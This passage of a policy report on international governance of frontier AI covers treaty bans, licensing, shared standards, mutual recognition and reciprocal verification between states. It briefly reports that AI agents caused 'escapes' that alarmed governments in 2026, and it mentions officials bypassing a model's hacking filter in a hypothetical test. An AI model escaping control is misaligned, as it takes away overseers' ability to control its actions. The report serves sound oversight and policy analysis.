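Shipping is a less encouraging precedent. The IMO adopts common rules, but the state where a ship is registered has the main duty to enforce them, and an owner can register almost anywhere. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register some of the world's largest fleets, mostly for foreign owners. So jurisdiction shopping can survive under common rules if some states enforce them less well than others. Port states partly compensate by boarding foreign ships and detaining unsafe ones, and European ports inspect ships from badly performing registries more often. In the AI equivalent, B would keep the right to test Kestrel even though A has a certificate,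 but Kestrel's developer would then face two authorities again.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that pressure can work without a formal trade ban. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes banks elsewhere wary of customers there. According to Ho and colleagues, many states that are not full members adopt its standards because they consider them to be in their own interest. But Iran and North Korea have been on its blacklist for years, so public listing has little effect on a government that already accepts isolation. The FATF also learned to grade a country's laws separately from how well they work, since a parliament can pass a good law that nobody enforces. Judging how well the rules work would be even harder for AI, because an auditor would have very few decisions to examine if a regulator handled only three frontier models a year.

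### Treaties that stop frontier development

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues in 2023, would remove the licensing problem by allowing only one developer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a threshold, with 10^24 operations as the suggested level. National authorities would oversee smaller but still advanced runs through reports and audits.

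Member states would make cloud companies refuse larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this needed no new domestic monitoring, since these companies already track how customers use their machines. Members would also keep advanced chips from states that did not join or broke the rules. A rule for cloud companies would not reach developers with their own data centres, so the law would have to cover them separately.

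Inside the consortium, researchers would work under military levels of security and look for safer ways to build AI. They would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would build more capable models only if that succeeded. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as medical discoveries. *Taking control* (2023) paired the same consortium with a global cap on computation, so that its researchers would not have to race anyone.

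The paper acknowledges that a single laboratory might find fewer good ideas than many competing ones, and suggests a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a fallback. It also acknowledges that open recruitment conflicts with secrecy, and that a computation threshold may stop working if training becomes efficient enough. It leaves political feasibility aside. A further problem is that the body building the most powerful models would also decide whether they were safe, which is the conflict of interest that a licensing authority exists to prevent.

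MIRI's draft of November 2025 is much more detailed. It sets limits according to the computation used in training:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption |

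The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in *Certified Safe*. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the limit to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, because many of the weights are already public. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop developers from improving them substantially.

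If Kestrel's developer wanted to do a training run of 10^23 operations, it would show its training code and data to the coalition's technical body. An inspector from each of the two powers would visit the data centre to check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. Training could start once both had agreed in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes, and Article IV does not limit the reasons. The technical body could then monitor the run and pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt safe activities, such as training for self-driving cars or medical technology, from the normal limits, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

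To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires states to move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to do a run of 10^22 operations and about two years to do one of 10^24, so a secret violation on a small cluster would be very slow.

Better algorithms would gradually undermine a limit on training computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls each year to a third of what it was. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 operations would match one of 10^24 today. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better chips, and states would interview researchers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research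 is normally a bad idea. Against a country that breaks the rules or stays outside the agreement, the coalition would start with export controls and economic sanctions and could then disrupt the country's AI project by other means.

The case for a ban is also a case against licensing. Proponents of a ban argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align an advanced AI with human values. An authority that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one has no sound basis for approving either. This objection is serious but not decisive, because a strict licensing authority could refuse every application until someone developed a convincing test. In practice, such an authority would face many applicants and political pressure to approve something, whereas under a treaty ban the burden would fall on whoever wanted to change the treaty.

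Whether a halt is justified depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and would accept a halt of several decades. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that developers will solve the problem as they go along, has little reason to give up decades of better medicine and science. The draft would also give two rivals a veto over each other's industry. Fear of retaliation might keep them from using the veto for commercial advantage, but that fear could just as easily lead both to refuse everything.

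Numerical limits also invite evasion. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on legal rules that rely on badly chosen terms, gives the example of the 1967 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it did not count as being in orbit. The two sides did not agree on a better definition until 1979. MIRI's limit on further training closes one such gap in advance, but developers would look for others, such as letting an old model compute for longer to get better answers.

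### Which parts need to be international

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* applies its four reasons for common action, including regulatory arbitrage, to nine policy areas. It finds strong benefits in five: oversight of companies that provide computing power, labels that show where content came from, model evaluation, incident monitoring, and risk management procedures. It finds lower or mixed benefits in the other four: data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution, and bias reduction.

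Three of the five strong areas (evaluation, incidents and risk management) supply evidence that a licensing authority would use, but permission to release a model is not one of the nine areas. The framework therefore supports common tests and shared incident reports more clearly than it supports a world licence. A state could adopt the tests and reports and still decide for itself whether a model may be released.

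The framework's low score for chip distribution seems to count against the treaties, which depend on knowing where the chips are. The framework and the treaties probably differ on this because they have different aims. The framework ranks issues by general reasons for cooperation, while Scher and colleagues want to make one kind of development impossible everywhere, and chips are the most practical thing to count for that purpose.

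### What governments agreed to in 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at AI companies, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff at several rival AI companies wanted the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

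Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement at the UN on 21 September. Stubb's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with the names of 22 leaders from the European Commission and 20 states, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

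Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is more accurate than OpenAI's, because the institution in the statement would have no power to permit or refuse a model. The demand for mandatory testing is not authorization either, because it does not specify who would judge the results or whether a bad result would stop a release. Hindustan Times (2026) adds that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

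None of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) was among the first signatories. This would matter a good deal for a new agency modelled on the IAEA, which would refer serious breaches to the Council, where any of the five can veto a response. Among the signatories, though, the Commission can fine developers and restrict their models, and the Netherlands already controls exports of equipment for making advanced chips. The signatories could start a certification scheme in their own markets, though the statement does not propose one.

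WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the statement and urged member states to explore such an institution. Days earlier he had warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, but the United States refused to support a new global structure.

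In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can limit the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Amodei's outline of 30 November dealt mainly with American law and left an agreement with China for the US government to seek. By then the red-lines campaign's deadline was a month away, and the leaders' statement had asked governments only to explore creating an institution.

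### Slow talks, absent states and weak standards

International negotiation is slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that setting standards with many parties takes time, and that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A treaty that named a threshold in its main text could be obsolete before it came into force.

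One reply is to make the rules easy to change. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the computation limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. This would make the treaty faster to update, but it wouldn't speed up the first negotiation. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of frontier or like-minded states could act first on urgent risks, though they add that such a group may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

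A state can also legislate while it waits for an international agreement. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reported the advice of an expert meeting on a law Britain was then preparing. The law could cover foreign companies whose systems might have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and keep the power to intervene in an emergency. Caputo and colleagues accept that no state can build an international system of such assurances alone.

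Some designs tolerate holdouts better than others. A certification scheme can work without a country that has few chips and little talent, but MIRI's draft agreement fails if any country able to build superintelligence stays out. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else with security guarantees, access to computing facilities and, if necessary, economic sanctions. They note that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT and could do something similar for AI. Still, four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and although that record would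 be a success for most arms control agreements, a similar one would mean that MIRI's had failed completely.

The third objection is that any standard everyone accepts will be weak. If country A wants 60 days of testing, B wants 30 and C wants none, an agreement that needs C's consent will require very little. A and B might then relax their own rules, since the public would take a certificate as a sign that the minimum is good enough. Defenders of a common standard usually reply that it is only a floor, so A could keep its 60 days. But A's developers would then complain that their rivals in C face no testing requirement, and would add that C has international approval.

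How much a veto weakens a standard depends on what happens when states fail to agree. In an organisation that starts with no rules, a state can block a strict standard by withholding its consent, and developers carry on as before. MIRI's draft starts from a ban, so a deadlock between the United States and China would leave the ban in place. This advantage would fade if the research restrictions failed, because the two governments would then have to keep agreeing on lower limits to keep the rule as strict as it was.

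## Shared standards and mutual recognition

States can bring their rules on frontier AI closer together without a world licensor or a treaty ban. They can use the same tests, pass the same laws, or accept each other's approvals. Governments and companies call all three "shared standards", which makes it easy to overestimate how much states have agreed on.

### Four kinds of agreement

| What states share | What they have settled | What each state still decides |
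| --- | --- | --- |
| A test method | How to measure an ability | How much of that ability is too much |
| A risk threshold | Which result calls for action | What the developer must then do |
| A legal duty (harmonisation) | What the law requires | Whether a particular model meets the requirement |
| Approvals (mutual recognition) | That one state's approval counts in the other | Whether to make exceptions, if the agreement allows them |

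Suppose countries A and B both test Kestrel on the same 100 hacking tasks, and it completes 30 in each country. A treats a score of 40 or higher as dangerous, while B sets the threshold at 25, so only B takes action.

A then adopts B's threshold of 25, but A's law only requires the developer to publish a risk report, while B's law forbids release without permission. Kestrel goes on sale in A but stays off the market in B.

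Next, A copies B's law. Kestrel's developer adds a filter that blocks hacking requests in both countries. Officials in A find the filter good enough, but officials in B get past it in an afternoon and refuse the model. The two countries now have the same test, threshold and law, but still reach different decisions. Kestrel could go on sale in B only if B had also promised to accept A's approval. B would then need some way to act on what its own officials had found.

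Even to share a test method, two countries have to agree on the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools the model may use, as well as on the tasks. If Kestrel has a one in five chance of completing a task on each attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt will record a success 20% of the time, while a laboratory that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will do so about 89% of the time.

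### The codes, tests and reports already in use

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a common way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a framework for managing systemic risks, evaluate each model, and send the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. The AI Office supervises these models for the whole EU, so member states do not need to recognise one another's approvals.

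The Code does much less to set a common threshold. Each company defines its own risk tiers and decides which level it will accept, so two signatories could get the same test result and respond differently. Coverage is also incomplete, since Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Outside the EU, the rules are less compatible. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that the Code, American state laws and the voluntary commitments made to the White House do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Companies can reconcile some of these differences themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's law and the AI Act in one document by using "systemic risk" for the dangers in both. This makes compliance cheaper for OpenAI, but California and the EU can still judge the same model differently.

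Government testers have concentrated on testing methods, working through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government, it changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, where Britain became its coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

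The network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, hallucination and multilingual ability. The second tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B). *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the testers translated questions into ten languages, producing 6,000 new prompts. They also ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 agent tasks. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

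In the multilingual tests, the models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the size of the gap depended on the type of harm. Automated graders and human reviewers also disagreed about some answers. These differences matter for mutual recognition. If A has tested Kestrel's safeguards only in English, its approval provides little evidence of how the model will behave in a country whose people speak Swahili or Telugu.

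In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), on automated evaluation of language models. In the United States, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* had already announced a list of agreed practices and open questions. The new guidance does not cover agents, the most urgent part of the problem. Agents caused the escapes that alarmed governments that summer, and members were still discussing how to evaluate them at the July meeting in Seoul.

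Companies also answer a G7 questionnaire about how they manage risk. The OECD publishes the answers and has begun a *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. One company describes structured scorecards it uses to assess risks during development and deployment. The answers make companies easier to compare, but participation is voluntary and the OECD does not approve or refuse models.

ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Auditors can certify that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but a certified company can still build a dangerous model, because certification covers the company's procedures rather than the safety of its models.

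### OpenAI's proposal and Britain's G20 plan

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI called on the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. The company argued that when countries test models differently and define incidents differently, they find it hard to compare risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects that the standards could cover:

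- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research inside a company AI does by itself;
- which automated research should trigger an immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would lead work on the standards with national industry bodies and foreign safety institutes. OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law.

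OpenAI's comparison with aviation correctly notes that countries share technical standards for aircraft while keeping their own authority. But it omits that countries also forbid airliners to carry passengers without a certificate, and that an authority uses the standards to decide whether to issue one. Without such a decision, A and B could use a common measurement of Kestrel to judge how worried to be, but neither would have the power to act.

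OpenAI has supported firmer rules in the United States. Khan analyses its June 2026 blueprint for American law, which would require developers to submit models to CAISI for evaluation before release. However, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI therefore accepts mandatory testing, but neither proposal includes authorization.

In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). That access would give small countries a good reason to join, but it would do less to attract China, which builds its own frontier models.

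Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a broader plan at the UN the day after OpenAI's proposal. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. Burnham hopes leaders will agree a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four parts: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage risk, and public benefit.

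Governments could write the first three into law as common duties, though none of them includes a power to refuse a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. The AI Security Institute, which is due to propose technical standards for the G20 to discuss, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it did not seek to mandate requirements for developers. It expects best practice to come first and perhaps inform formal standards later.

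The plan also needs support from governments that may not give it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain must win the backing of the United States and China. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays Politico's reporting, few people know what form the compact will take, and the American government resists international regulation. One senior figure spoke of building something like a coalition of the willing.

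Britain's renewed partnership with Canada already includes work on compatible security standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. This still falls short of Canada accepting a British decision to release a model.

Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal to certify states, argued for standards in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026. He sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China at present, and proposes a new international body for AI standards, modelled partly on the boards that set rules for global finance. Choosing the members of such a body involves a trade-off. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rated a group of like-minded states high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. The paper describes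 such a group as well suited to setting safety thresholds because its members have similar attitudes to risk.

### How aviation authorities rely on each other

A type certificate is an authority's approval of an aircraft design. An American manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in both the United States and Europe needs one from the FAA and another from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Under an agreement in force since 2011, EASA can base its decision largely on the FAA's work, through a procedure called validation:

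1. The manufacturer applies to the FAA, which examines the design under American rules.
2. The manufacturer also applies for a European certificate, and the FAA passes the application to EASA.
3. EASA studies the design and chooses what to examine itself. It looks mainly at new or unusual features and at points where European rules differ.
4. For the rest, EASA accepts the FAA's finding that the design complies.
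5. EASA issues its own certificate, with extra conditions if it wants them.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, accepts many smaller American-approved changes and parts with little or no review. For a new airliner, it makes the final decision itself but saves time by not repeating every test. This is weaker than full mutual recognition, under which the American certificate would be enough.

Validation failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017 and EASA followed the same month. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty part could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development but did not give the FAA a complete and current account of how it worked. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work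 on the FAA's behalf.

Foreign authorities relied on the FAA to review much of the 737 MAX's flight control system. Boeing had not presented MCAS as a new and critical feature, so they had little reason to examine it closely. Brazil's regulator listed MCAS among the changes pilots should learn about, but it approved the aircraft too. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

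The third step was the weak point. The second authority decides what to examine based on a description prepared by the manufacturer and the first authority, so it can easily miss a danger that the description leaves out. In Kestrel's case, officials in B would see which abilities A had tested and might never think to look for one that A had overlooked.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so the next day, both before the FAA acted on 13 March. The EU's regulator, EASA, then carried out its own review and flight tests of the redesign rather than leave this to the FAA. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA and with some different conditions. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

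In December 2020 Congress made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over company employees who do work on its behalf. EASA has since looked more closely at the critical parts of American designs. Both agencies kept validation, which now takes more work but still avoids two complete examinations of each aircraft.

EASA could investigate the Boeing 737 MAX because it had its own engineers and test pilots. Few governments have comparable staff for frontier AI. A country without them would save the most by accepting foreign approvals, but would also be the least able to notice when an approval was wrong.

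### How common rules change the gain from moving

In the earlier example, a developer earned 100, complying with A's rules cost 12, and moving to C cost 5. If A regulates only developers on its territory and C has no rules, the developer saves 7 by moving. Common standards remove that saving by adding compliance costs in C.

| Situation | Stay in A | Move to C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C has no rules | 88 | 95 |
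| Complying in C costs 8 | 88 | 87 |
| Complying in C costs 12 and C approves everyone, while A refuses one developer in five | 68 | 83 |
| A regulates its own market but accepts C's approval, which costs 4 | 88 | 91 |

The second row shows that the developer stays as long as the gap in compliance costs is smaller than the cost of moving. The two countries therefore do not need identical rules, and partial harmonisation could remove most of the incentive to leave.

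The third row shows that developers can still gain by moving between countries whose laws have the same wording. A and C have the same law, but a developer that fears refusal gains 15 by moving to the country whose officials never refuse. States that want to prevent this have to compare how their regulators decide as well as their statutes.

The last row shows a problem that mutual recognition creates. When A applied its own test to every model sold in its market, moving did not help a developer. Once A accepts C's approval, the developer can get approved in C, avoid A's test and keep A's customers. If C also accepts applications from foreign firms, the developer can do this without moving, and keeps 96.

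But recognition also spares developers a second application. If A and B each require a full application costing 12, a developer that sells in both countries keeps 76. If one approval is enough, it keeps 88, and customers in the second country get the model sooner. The case for recognition is therefore good between regulators of similar quality and poor when one of them is much more lenient.

### Immature tests, slow updates and lenient regulators

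A common standard requires agreed tests and definitions. Khan writes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or models' abilities with cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Legal definitions can also take years to settle. She notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not decided which incidents count.

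This objection applies more strongly to common approvals than to joint testing. Countries can learn from running the same test even if it is poor, because they find out where their results differ and why, as the institutes did with languages and automated graders. They should be slower to promise that a model that passes in one country can be sold in another.

Standards also go out of date, since an ISO standard usually takes about three years to write and several generations of models are released and replaced in that time. The *Titanic* carried more lifeboats than British rules required in 1912, because officials had written the rules for much smaller ships and had not updated them. An AI standard could go wrong in the same way if it listed particular tests and companies then treated passing them as proof of safety.

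States can reduce this risk by putting broad duties in the law and the specific tests in guidance that experts revise often. But Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, usually a large developer. Public consultation and written reasons for each change would help, though they would also slow the updates.

Lenient regulators are the hardest problem. Suppose five countries accept one another's approvals, and each would wrongly approve a certain dangerous model one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent and the developer may apply to all five, the chance that at least one approves the model, admitting it to all five markets, is about 41%. EU medical device law addresses a similar temptation to shop around for approval. Manufacturers may not apply to two certifying bodies at once for the same assessment,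 and must disclose earlier refusals. An AI agreement could adopt both rules and recognise approvals only from the developer's home state.

Defenders of recognition have two further safeguards. One is an equivalence review, in which A examines C's regulator before accepting its decisions and repeats the examination later. The EU has a similar system for privacy, and lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate. It can withdraw that judgement, but the process may be slow. The first arrangement with the United States began in 2000, and the EU's highest court did not strike it down until 2015.

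The other is a safeguard clause, which lets a country suspend recognition when it sees a serious danger. The groundings of March 2019 illustrate why countries should keep this power. Caputo and colleagues wanted Britain to keep a similar power for emergencies. The clause works quite well for hosted models but is nearly useless once people in B have downloaded the weights.

A common minimum lets each state demand more, but this freedom conflicts with full recognition of other states' approvals. If state A requires 60 days of testing and the common minimum is 30, A cannot require the extra 30 days for a model from state C while also promising to accept C's approval.

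States could avoid much of this conflict by recognising each other's evidence instead of each other's decisions. Governments have done this for chemicals since 1981 under an OECD system. Participating countries accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratory used agreed test methods and passed inspection, but each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. For Kestrel, B would accept A's test records instead of making the developer repeat the work. B would then run a few tests of its own and make its own decision. The developer would wait a little longer than under full recognition, but a lenient approval in C would not bind other states.

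## Reciprocal verification: states checking each other without a common licensor

Country B can accept country A's test records for Kestrel only if it believes them. Canada may well believe Britain's records, but the United States and China trust each other much less, and neither is likely to let the other, or an international agency, decide what its companies may release. Under reciprocal verification, each country would keep that decision and let the other check only that it had applied the agreed safeguards.

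### What inspectors can establish

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) defines verification as any process by which the states in an agreement can assess each other's compliance. Inspectors from B check only whether A did what it had agreed to do, whereas a licensing authority judges whether Kestrel is acceptable.

Suppose A and B agree that every frontier model must take a particular biological weapons test before release, and that developers must fix and retest any model that scores above 20. Inspectors can establish that Kestrel took the test, that it scored 12, and that the version on sale is the one tested. But if the test misses a way of making a dangerous virus, Kestrel could still be dangerous even though it complies with the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also separates the problem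 of verifying compliance with a technical rule from the problem of whether the rule achieves its purpose.

Some people use "verification" more broadly. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board in which verification includes confirming that a developer has conducted safety testing properly. Rival states may never agree on what "properly" means. Checking whether a developer has run a list of specific tests is easier, though the list goes out of date sooner.

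### Why rivals might accept it

Suppose countries A and B each gain 3 if both test their models thoroughly, and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Without any checks, each country does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and gain 1 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Harack and colleagues use to explain why states may be unable to make deals they would all prefer.

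Now suppose that B can sometimes catch A rushing and responds by rushing too. A still gains 4 if it rushes undetected, but only 1 if B catches it. If the chance of detection is above one in three, A does better by keeping its promise, so verification doesn't have to be perfect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) describes verification as a way to give one party greater confidence in another.

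But if a secret head start were worth 10 instead of 4, B would need to catch A about 78% of the time. People who expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage should therefore demand much better verification than people who expect it to gain a few months of extra sales.

The other attraction is that neither country has to accept a common authority. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the UN to have a central role. Given these positions, an agency that could refuse an American model is unlikely to be created. Reciprocal verification would leave that decision to American officials. But Trump also objected to anything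 that would "control or stifle" the technology, which might rule out promising China anything about testing.

Doing without a common authority has drawbacks for states. If A and B promise very little, their inspectors can only check that those limited promises are kept. A country outside the agreement, such as Kenya, would have no vote on the tests and might not see the results. And if A and B disagree about whether a breach occurred, no neutral body can settle the matter unless they create one.

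### How an arrangement could work

Each country would begin by declaring its large data centres, the number of AI chips in each, and the frontier models its developers are training or using. B could check A's chip totals against chip makers' sales records, a method called chip accounting. It could also use satellites and intelligence services to look for large buildings and power supplies missing from A's declaration. Harack and colleagues think such methods can reveal the broad shape of a rival's computing, but cannot reliably show what the chips compute.

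Chip accounting will become harder as more countries make their own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tries to build its own supply (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). American sales records will cover less of China's stock as that supply grows, so inspectors would also have to count chips at Chinese factories.

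Next, the two governments would agree which tests a model must take before release. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to measure how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk seemed unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and test again before large-scale deployment. To make this checkable, the governments would also have to agree what score counts as unmanageable and how much a developer may change a tested model before retesting it.

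Harack and colleagues advise states to keep part of their own tests secret, so that developers cannot prepare for them. But a state has good reason to worry about secret foreign software that examines its best model. Harack and colleagues therefore want public research on ways to prove that a secret test does what its owner claims.

At intervals during training, the developer would then compute a short string, called a cryptographic commitment, from Kestrel's code, data and weights and give it to B. The string does not reveal the files, but it lets the developer prove later that it has not altered them. B could choose parts of the training record at random and have trusted computers repeat them. Suppose the record has 1,000 entries and 5% are false. A random check of 60 entries would find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. If only one entry is false, the same check would find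 it 6% of the time. Sampling is therefore weak evidence that a data centre never did one forbidden thing, even when it is good evidence of what the centre mostly did.

The developer will not want to give Kestrel's weights to a foreign government, and B will not want to reveal its secret tests. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that A and B would build, maintain and secure together. The developer would send the centre the encrypted weights, and B would send its tests. The centre would check the weights against the earlier commitment, run the tests, and release only the results.

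Governments would also have to disclose something about their own reviews. The American framework for reviewing frontier models is secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the US has for decades published export-control thresholds for encryption and computing hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. If Washington did the same for AI, Beijing could know which models an American review covers without seeing the tests.

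Inspectors could then visit data centres to confirm that the hardware matches the declaration and that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. They could also interview staff. Resident evaluators, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could see much more, but Beijing would give their reports little weight if the companies had chosen them. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

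The commitment that AI companies signed at the White House in September has a similar limitation. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each company can choose its own external auditor, who does not need a government licence. Cato, a libertarian think tank, welcomes this flexibility. The arrangement may work well inside the United States, but a rival state would want some say in choosing the auditors. Placing a Chinese official in Anthropic's offices would reassure Beijing but alarm Washington. Evaluators from a third country might be an acceptable compromise, especially if they answered only a fixed list of questions, such as whether Kestrel underwent the agreed tests before staff began using it.

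Whistleblowers could report what inspectors miss. Baker and colleagues propose confidential programmes with a narrow scope, so that an employee could report a secret training run without revealing everything else the company does. Protecting that employee would be difficult, because a government may treat any report to foreign inspectors as espionage. The agreement would have to require each state to make such reports legal.

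If B suspected a breach, it could ask for an explanation and then a special inspection. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal itself a breach, and that states can presume a country that will not cooperate is hiding a violation. A joint commission could deal with honest mistakes, such as a miscounted shipment of chips. If talks failed, B could publicise the breach, impose sanctions or suspend its own promises.

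None of these responses would take Kestrel off the market in A, and an inspection might take weeks. B would therefore be wise to keep the power to block models in its own market. Some monitoring tools could also enforce the rules directly. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### How ready the tools are

Harack and colleagues estimated which kinds of agreement states could verify in 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

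| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
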